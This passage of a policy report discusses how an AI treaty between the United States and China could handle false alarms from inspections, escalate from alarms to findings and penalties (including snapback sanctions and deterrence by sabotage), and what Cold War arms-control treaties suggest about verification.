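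IFP recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. It also recommends that countries with national AI institutes jointly build technical capacity for verification. The United States and China could begin this work without agreeing on any limit. For example, engineers from both countries could try to defeat the same network tap in an ordinary data centre with no frontier models.

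## What happens when a check fails

Any monitoring equipment that the United States and China agreed on would sometimes raise false alarms. Negotiators therefore have to decide in advance how an alarm leads to a finding of a violation, and how a finding leads to a penalty.

### Why one alarm is weak evidence

Suppose inspectors check 200 data centres, of which 2 are in breach. The check catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 5% of compliant sites. On average it flags 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 sites in breach and 0.05 × 198 = 9.9 compliant ones, so only about 15% of flagged sites are in breach. Most flags are false alarms, even with a low error rate, because there are 99 compliant sites for every one in breach.

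A second check of the same quality changes the picture if its errors are unrelated to those of the first.

| Inspectors suspect a site if | Breaches caught | Innocent sites flagged | Chance that a flagged site is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check flags it | 90% | 9.9 | 15% |
| Either of two checks flags it | 99% | 19.3 | 9% |
| Both of two checks flag it | 81% | 0.5 | 77% |
| All of three checks flag it | 73% | 0.02 | 98% |

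Adding verification methods helps only if inspectors know how they will combine the results. If they act on any single alarm, they will catch more breaches but have too many false leads to follow, while requiring several alarms will make them miss more breaches.

The two checks' errors must also be unrelated. For example, an unusual cooling system might distort both a power meter and a heat sensor. If half of the wrongly flagged sites also failed the second check, a site flagged twice would be in violation only 25% of the time. A power reading combined with staff interviews is therefore better evidence than two power readings. *Verification for International AI Governance* recommends combining tools that make up for each other's weaknesses, because every tool is imperfect.

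Given these figures, automatic penalties seem unwise for most technical checks. If inspectors repeated the single check every month, they would wrongly flag 46% of compliant sites at least once a year. If a treaty ended at the first alarm, it would have about a 1 in 26,000 chance of getting through its first round of checks without a false alarm. Automatic penalties suit failures that nobody can dispute, such as not admitting inspectors by a deadline.

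The result also depends on how common cheating is. If 20 of the 200 sites were in breach, a site with a single alarm would have a 67% chance of being one of them. An alarm at a site that an informant has already named therefore deserves a stronger response than the same alarm in a routine sweep.

### From alarm to finding

The easiest response to an anomaly is to repeat the measurement. An anomaly caused by a random hardware fault should disappear when the verifier reruns the computation, but one caused by a false declaration will not. If the mismatch remains, Baker and colleagues suggest asking the prover for an explanation, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. Cold War arms control used such commissions to settle misunderstandings before they became accusations.

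An unsatisfactory answer would lead to a focused investigation, with more random samples, interviews and satellite images of the suspect site. The IAEA does something similar when its inspectors recount a nuclear facility's entire inventory, which is slow and expensive. The cost gives operators a reason to keep their records in order.

After that, the verifier could ask for more intrusive checks. Tests that normally report only a pass or a fail could reveal more detail, and people, at first the prover's own employees, could read the prover's files. Letting the verifier read the code directly would come last, because it gives up confidentiality.

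The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues specifies who would make these decisions.

| Step | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Request for an explanation | Any member state | 36 hours to acknowledge it, 5 days to explain |
| Short-notice inspection | The governing council, by consensus | Access within 24 hours of the decision |
| Finding of a violation | The council | No deadline |
| More monitoring, surrender of AI hardware or a call for sanctions | The council, which relies on members to impose sanctions | No deadline |

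While inspectors wait for access, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year, and false alarms could use up that quota quickly. If all 200 data centres in the example were in one country, inspecting every flagged site would use up the quota in the second round.

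The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues based this procedure, allows ten days for an explanation. They warn that even five days may be too long. At the speeds assumed earlier, 10,000 chips perform about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP a day, so they would pass the proposed AI treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three days. Inspectors would get in at least six days after the first query, and by then the chips could have done twice the permitted amount. Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, the same chips would need almost eight years, so a six-day delay would hardly matter. Strict limits therefore need a faster procedure as well as better detection.

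Baker and colleagues suggest a precautionary pause for emergencies, in which the prover switches off some or all of its declared clusters during the investigation. If chips rent for $2 an hour, pausing 10,000 of them for six days costs $2.9 million. If the chance of a real breach is 15%, the pause is worthwhile when it would prevent more than about $19 million of harm from such a breach. Pausing a million chips would cost about $290 million and interrupt services for many people who had done nothing wrong. Neither pause would stop undeclared chips from being used.

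A state could abuse the right to demand pauses by calling one whenever its rival was close to finishing an important model. Requiring the accuser to compensate the owner after a false alarm would discourage this. The payment should be small enough that a state with real but inconclusive evidence still demands a pause.

The last step is to restore the prover's capacity. A prover cleared of suspicion should get all of it back at once, while one that broke a rule might get it back in stages under closer monitoring. The draft's article on disputes does not explain how penalties can be lifted after a member corrects a violation. If lifting them required a unanimous council vote, one rival could keep the other under penalty indefinitely, leaving the offender little reason to comply again.

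### Graded penalties and deposits

Inspectors will often find evidence that suggests a violation but doesn't prove it. Baker and colleagues propose imposing a partial penalty in such cases, or a full one with some probability. Otherwise a cheat could commit a series of ambiguous violations that together amount to a serious one.

The next table compares three ways to set a penalty based on the two independent checks. The graded rule imposes 15% of the full penalty after the first alarm and raises it to 77% after the second, in line with the chance of guilt at each stage.

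| Rule | Expected share of the full penalty for a violator | Expected share for a compliant site |
|---|---|---|
| Full penalty after one alarm | 90% | 5% |
| Full penalty only after two alarms | 81% | 0.25% |
| Graded penalty | 64% | 0.9% |

Waiting for the second alarm before acting is the best way to tell violators from compliant parties. The graded rule is useful when a second check is impossible or too slow, or when the prover has obstructed it.

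Deposits would make penalties easier to collect. Each party would place money with a neutral holder when it joined, and would lose some or all of it after a finding against it. If a company could gain $500 million by cheating and would forfeit its deposit 81% of the time, the deposit would have to be at least about $620 million to cancel the expected gain. With a deposit of that size, a compliant company would lose an average of about $1.5 million to false alarms in each round of checks.

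A deposit this large would shut out small developers, so a regulator would have to scale it to the size of the training run. It would also do little to restrain a state that expected a decisive military advantage, because no realistic sum would outweigh that advantage. Rival states would struggle to find a holder that neither could pressure. Deposits are therefore better suited to companies under the same government than to a treaty between great powers.

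### Comparing the responses

| Response | Speed | Reversibility | Harm to innocent parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended cloud service | Minutes to hours | High | The customer's own users |
| Suspended chip deliveries | Immediate, but existing chips keep working | High | Suppliers and civilian buyers |
| Lapsed chip licences | By the end of the licence period | High | Everyone who relies on the chips |
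| Forfeited deposit | Days after a finding | High, through a refund | Mostly shareholders or taxpayers |
| Fine | Months or years, with appeals | High, through a refund | Mostly shareholders |
| Trade sanctions | Weeks to impose, often years to have an effect | Easy in law, hard in politics | The general population and trading partners |
| Release of all parties from their limits | Immediate | Low, because new models remain | Everyone exposed to the renewed race |
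| Sabotage | Minutes to days, if prepared | Very low | Nearby civilians, and many more if it leads to war |

Suspending cloud service is the best early response where it is available, because the provider can act quickly and restore service if the alarm proves false. Irreversible responses need much stronger evidence. A regulator might reasonably suspend a customer for two days over a 15% chance of a violation, but no government should abandon a treaty over the same level of suspicion.

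Still, the easiest response for rival states is to release everyone from their limits, because this requires no court or council. Aarne and Petrie describe agreements that rely on verification without direct enforcement. If one state breaks the rules, the others retaliate in other ways, probably including by no longer complying themselves. This leaves everyone in more danger, including the states that kept their word.

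A milder version would let the other side match the breach, for example with one training run of the same size, while the other limits stayed in force. This would be easier to carry out than a threat to end the whole agreement over one run. But it would weaken staged commitments, in which modest checks are enough only because a small breach puts the whole agreement at risk.

### Sanctions that return automatically

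A council whose members hold vetoes may never agree on a penalty. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran avoided this problem by changing what a veto could block. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015) provided for the sanctions to return in three steps, a process usually called snapback:

1. A state in the deal notifies the Security Council of an issue that it believes is a significant failure to comply.
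2. The Council votes within 30 days on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the resolution fails, all the earlier sanctions return after the thirtieth day.

Any permanent member, including the one that complained, could veto the resolution, and a veto would bring sanctions back. The complaining state could stop the process within the 30 days by reporting that the parties had resolved the issue. To protect companies that had traded in good faith, the sanctions would not apply retroactively to permitted business.

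The deal also had its own dispute process, which normally came first. *A quick guide to the JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism* (Hickey, 2020) lists 15 days for a joint commission, 15 for foreign ministers or an advisory board, 5 for the commission to consider their opinion and 30 at the Security Council. The whole process took at least 65 days, enough time for 10,000 AI chips to complete a training run of about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

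The actual delay was much longer. The United States left the deal in 2018, while Iran was still complying, and Iran began to break its limits in 2019. Britain, France and Germany started the dispute process in January 2020 but did not notify the Security Council until 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the mechanism was due to expire. Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back*, an interview with the arms control expert Kelsey Davenport, explains that if they had waited longer they would have lost the mechanism, and the Council was unlikely to agree on new sanctions.

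On 19 September, four Security Council members voted to keep the sanctions on Iran lifted, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The sanctions returned on 28 September despite opposition from Russia and China, as the designers of the voting rule had intended.

The sanctions were less effective at restoring compliance. *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran said it would suspend a new inspection arrangement. In the interview, Davenport expected little economic effect because American sanctions had already ended most trade with Iran, and warned that Russia and China might not enforce the UN measures.

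The dispute then spread to the bodies meant to monitor the sanctions. In August 2026, the UN Security Council had still not agreed on who would lead its committees (Massoud, 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*). On 9 September, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Council for non-compliance (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). Eight days later, Russia and China vetoed a renewal of the mandate for experts to monitor the sanctions. The expert panel had never had any members because the Council did not approve the candidates (Associated Press, 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts*).

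An AI agreement that copied the Iranian mechanism would also need automatic funding and staffing for its inspectors, and it would work better with penalties that a few suppliers could impose themselves. For example, chip deliveries could stop after 30 days unless the council voted to continue them. But the Iran deal let a state start the process if it believed another had failed to comply, with no standard of proof. Under an AI agreement with the same rule, either power could use a false alarm as an excuse to restore restrictions on the other. Requiring evidence from two independent checks would make this harder.

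### Deterrence by sabotage

Some proposals rely on threats of force instead of sanctions. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can deter a rival from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage its projects with anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. The main attraction of this approach is that it could work against a state that had never signed an agreement.

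Critics doubt that governments could tell when a rival's project had become intolerable, or that sabotage would delay a dispersed project for long. They also fear that the victim would retaliate. False alarms make the danger worse. In the earlier example, a strike on a site flagged by two independent alarms would still have a 23% chance of hitting one that had broken no rule.

Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would allow sabotage and military strikes as a last resort, after sanctions and diplomacy, though states could skip those steps in an emergency. A state could act alone on credible evidence, but would have to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review each action afterwards. These rules could reduce misunderstandings between members. They offer less protection against a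 powerful attacker, because a council that works by consensus could not easily condemn a member. Countries outside the treaty would not be bound by the promise not to retaliate.

Iran's case also suggests that attacks can make verification harder. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran then suspended cooperation with inspectors. The Associated Press reports that inspectors have since been unable to verify the status of Iran's enriched uranium, which included 440.9 kilograms at up to 60% purity, close to weapons grade. AI chips and model weights would be easier to move than uranium, and a state that expected an attack would have good reason to disperse them.

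### Breaches that cannot be undone

A trained model's weights are a file, and anyone who copies them keeps a working model regardless of any later penalty. An inspector can watch the prover delete one copy but cannot prove that no others exist. Similarly, nobody can make researchers forget a forbidden training method once they have learned it. Penalties cannot undo either kind of violation, though they may still deter further ones.

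A thief could copy a trillion-parameter model in 33 minutes over the link of 1 gigabyte a second considered earlier, long before anyone had answered a request for an explanation. Copying would take 23 days over a connection limited to 1 megabyte a second, which could still carry about 250,000 tokens of text a second to users, at four bytes each. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size first would cut the copying time to just under six days, about the minimum time the draft treaty allows for an explanation and access to the site.

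Limits on outgoing data can give inspectors time to respond to a failed check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends close monitoring of the data centre and security strong enough to keep a model's weights inside it. The limits would have to cover every way data could leave, including storage devices that an employee could carry out.

Training needs similar controls before and during the run. A regulator could approve the plan in advance and require a check every three days. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 chips takes 29 days, so a developer that departed from the plan could complete only about a tenth of the run before the next check. A check after the run might be more thorough, but by then the developer would have the finished model.

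Checking runs beforehand burdens every developer, including honest ones. If the single check from the earlier example screened 200 planned runs, it would wrongly delay about ten. A delay of a few days is easier to remedy than a mistaken fine or sanction, so a regulator can justify it on weaker evidence.

Regulators must also decide what happens if they miss their own deadline. The default for publishing model weights should be to wait, because a developer cannot recall weights once they are published. The default for a model that hospitals already depend on should be to continue service unless inspectors find evidence of immediate danger.

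## Evidence from arms control on whether verification eases a race

Supporters of AI verification often cite nuclear arms control as proof that it can work. Amodo writes that verification technologies "enabled extraordinary international coordination on nuclear development". *Verification for International AI Governance* claims more narrowly that new ways of checking missiles eventually enabled the 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles. The arms control record also includes an unverified treaty that one party broke on a huge scale, and a well-verified treaty that expired in 2026 without a replacement.

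### Why states refuse inspections

Many rivals in an arms race would be better off if both spent less, but they rarely agree to do so. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) finds this explanation incomplete, because a state can remove its rival's fear by letting inspectors in, and examines why states so often refuse.

They answer that inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. A deal must therefore meet two requirements. Under the transparency requirement, the chance of detecting cheating must be high enough to deter it. Under the security requirement, the inspecting side must not learn so much that it would gain more by attacking or arming than by keeping the deal.

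Suppose deterring cheating requires a 70% chance of detecting it, and satellites and spies provide 40%. If inspections that raise the chance above 60% would leave the host dangerously exposed, no level of access suits both sides, even though both want a deal. A less revealing inspection method might raise that limit to 80%, and any access that gives a 70% to 80% chance of detection would then work. If satellites alone provided 70%, the two sides would not need inspections.

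The model implies that rivals could always reach a deal if monitoring revealed only whether each side was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. This assumes that a cheater makes little progress before the other side can react. The result fails if one period of cheating can win the race, as in the most extreme version of the repeated game.

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the agency that both hid weapons and protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Treating a refusal of inspection as a sign of guilt is therefore risky when a site holds other secrets, as a frontier AI laboratory does.

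Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or aircraft. Shipyards took years to build a battleship, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military planes, and limits on military aircraft would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

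The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's three settings (Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War) account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This makes the cases important, but it does not mean that the conflict between transparency and security caused all of that spending.

### Four treaties compared

| Agreement | What the parties counted | How they checked | What followed |
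|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (Strategic Arms Limitation Talks), 1972 | Missile silos and submarines | Satellites | A cap on launchers but not on warheads per missile |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | All land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 851 inspections in 13 years, and resident monitors at one factory on each side | The parties destroyed 2,692 missiles; the United States accused Russia of a violation in 2014 |
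| New START, 2010 | Deployed warheads, missiles, bombers and launchers | Up to 18 inspections a year by each side, data exchanges, satellites | Both sides met the limits by 2018; Russia suspended the treaty in 2023 and it expired in 2026 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Nothing | No inspections | The Soviet Union ran an enormous secret programme |

In 1964, the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles and bombers, with inspectors on the ground. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept such inspections either. By 1972, each side could count silos and submarines by satellite, so the SALT I negotiators limited those instead of the missiles themselves. Coe and Vaynman credit the satellites for the change, but they note that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States. The Soviet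 Union had largely caught up by 1972, so the comparison doesn't show whether better monitoring or a fairer deal made the difference. SALT I did not limit the number of warheads per missile, and both superpowers then added more.

The INF Treaty required inspections because the missiles it covered moved on trucks and could be hidden from satellites. American negotiators first demanded access "anytime, anywhere", then realised that Soviet inspectors would gain the same rights at American plants. One Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, two missiles whose first stages were identical. American engineers developed an X-ray sensor to measure a missile's second stage inside its closed canister at the factory gate. The sensor could distinguish the two missiles without revealing the SS-25's design.

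Stephen Steiner, the American representative, counted 540 INF Treaty inspections by the United States and 311 by the other parties, according to International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001). The US State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) instead lists 851 by the United States and 540 by the Soviet side. Since 851 is the sum of Steiner's two figures, the fact sheet probably mislabelled its inspection figures. It also lists 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles as destroyed.

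INF inspections ended in May 2001. The United States first accused Russia of breaking the treaty in July 2014, over a ground-launched cruise missile, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. Inspections might not have prevented the violation, because inspectors went to declared sites and Russia could have kept a new missile elsewhere. Detecting the violation did not restore compliance. The State Department repeated its finding every year until 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

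Under New START, inspectors could choose a missile at short notice and count its warheads, which the host could cover to hide their design (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*). buzb.uz's *New START expires* counts more than 300 inspections and 25,000 notifications over ten years. Russia stopped sending data in February 2023, according to the US State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025). American officials still found no large-scale activity above the limits, though they thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that they judged this without on-site inspections, and estimates that both arsenals could nearly double now that the treaty has expired. Talks on a replacement had not begun by late September 2026 (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control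 Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

The Biological Weapons Convention shows that an unverified ban can fail badly, but inspections might not have saved it, because the parties might never have signed a treaty that required them. Even after the Soviet programme came to light, the United States turned down routine inspections in 1991, mainly to protect its own biodefence work. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and that the plant around it is full of unrelated trade secrets. Later talks on inspections also failed over commercial confidentiality and export controls.

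### Verification, political will or weapons that mattered less

Verification may have made these deals possible. Alternatively, political will may have produced both the deals and the inspections, or states may have given up only weapons they no longer needed much.

Political will clearly mattered. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control to prevent war and to protect their shared dominance. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, asks why adversaries negotiate at all before asking how to enforce a deal. In the INF talks, Soviet leaders dropped their opposition to inspections after concluding that their generals mostly wanted to hide incompetence. At one point they offered more access than the United States would accept. Sensor technology does not explain the Soviet shift. Coe and Vaynman treat it as a new assessment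 of the security risk. But if a change of mind among leaders counts as a change in the risk, their theory is hard to distinguish from an explanation based on political will.

Political will alone was not enough, though. Less than a month before signing the INF Treaty, negotiators had agreed on which missiles to ban but were still arguing about verification.

The best evidence that verification has an independent effect comes from comparing weapons within a single negotiation, where the governments and the political climate are the same. In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground, where seismologists could not always distinguish tests from earthquakes. The Soviet Union had offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about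 how much doubt to accept, not findings from seismology. Interwar limits similarly covered ships but not aircraft, which were harder to check. These comparisons are imperfect, because governments may also have cared more about keeping the weapons that were harder to check.

The idea that states give up only what they no longer need explains part of New START. In March 2012, six years before the limits took effect, Russia declared 1,492 deployed warheads, already below the cap of 1,550, according to US State Department figures. The United States declared 1,737, which was above the cap. Russia still had to reduce its launchers and bombers from 881 to 800. The explanation fits the INF Treaty less well, since the American Pershing II threatened Soviet leaders in Moscow with very little warning. But both sides kept other nuclear weapons that could hit many of the same targets.

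The global nuclear stockpile has fallen from a peak of 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative says that a series of treaties helped reduce it. Much of the decline followed the end of the Cold War, which changed political will, the value of the weapons and access to military sites at the same time, so the size of the decline cannot show how much verification contributed.

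New START's collapse shows that good verification cannot keep a treaty in force once relations break down. The 1963 and interwar cases suggest that when rivals already want limits, the available checks help determine which weapons they limit. Competition can then move to weapons that remain unlimited, as it did with aircraft in the 1930s and with warheads after SALT I. Verification probably eased parts of these races, but there is much less evidence that it eased any race as a whole.

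Research on AI verification often takes political will as given, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explicitly assumes a substantial amount of it. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, expects oversight of frontier models to remain selective and less intrusive, but notes that strong political conditions can make verification more intensive, as they did for the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights.

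### Whether confidential computation loosens the constraint

The INF sensor allowed one check while revealing almost nothing else. Confidential computation could similarly limit disclosure in AI verification by releasing only the result of an agreed check. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran mutually inspected code on private data from several organisations. In Coe and Vaynman's model, confidential computation would let a host safely accept more monitoring.

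Harack considers today's technology probably good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it to protect state secrets from the United States or China. Daley warns that even with stronger encryption, a series of pass results with no other detail could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combined them with satellite images, power use and hiring records. The rival could also store the results and analyse them later with better AI.

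Daley expects this fear to reinforce itself. A state that worries about spying restricts access, which leaves doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the state more worried. Opponents such as Dodge and Hochberg (2026) already argue that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. To slow the cycle, Daley wants the inspected side to be able to check what inspectors collect, keep and disclose. Hosts can check closely, as the Soviets did when they later complained that the INF sensor's images were several centimetres larger than the agreed size.

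Confidential computation could help most with declared commercial data centres. It helps little with finding hidden chips, because inspectors may still have to search military sites. *Verification for International AI Governance* lists keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites as a best practice, which would mean inspectors come across fewer secrets.

### How AI differs from missiles

Arms inspectors visited missile bases controlled by governments, but private companies own most frontier AI data centres and keep secrets from one another as well as from foreign states. Private ownership could make inspection easier, because Coe and Vaynman expect less conflict at civilian sites with no security role. That advantage shrinks if armed forces and intelligence agencies use the same chips.

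AI has both civilian and military uses, which makes it more like interwar aircraft than like missiles. Coe and Vaynman point out that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian and military. That would have been easier to check but might have done too much harm to the civilian economy. A cap on all large data centres would also be easier to check but might do too much economic harm.

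AI also changes faster than arms control usually moves. Daley notes that scientists spent two decades developing monitoring for a complete nuclear test ban, while a frontier training run takes months. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete system early, with the legal authority to close its gaps quickly once there is political will. It predicts that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors managed.

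Inspectors could watch workers destroy an SS-20 missile, but they could not watch them destroy every copy of a model's weights. A leak during an inspection of an AI system would also do more harm, because stolen weights are ready to run, while a rival that stole a missile's blueprint would still have to build the missile. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* points out that measurement could identify a banned missile but cannot establish how a model will behave.

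Commercial value may be the most important difference. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is possible because arming is costly and the two sides can share the savings from avoiding it. Limiting missiles saved money, but limiting AI means giving up income and useful products. In a Hoover Institution working paper, Koonin likewise expects AI's benefits to make lasting restraint politically difficult. The gain from an AI agreement would have to come mainly from avoiding accidents, misuse or war, so a government that considers those dangers small has little reason to sign, however good the verification is.
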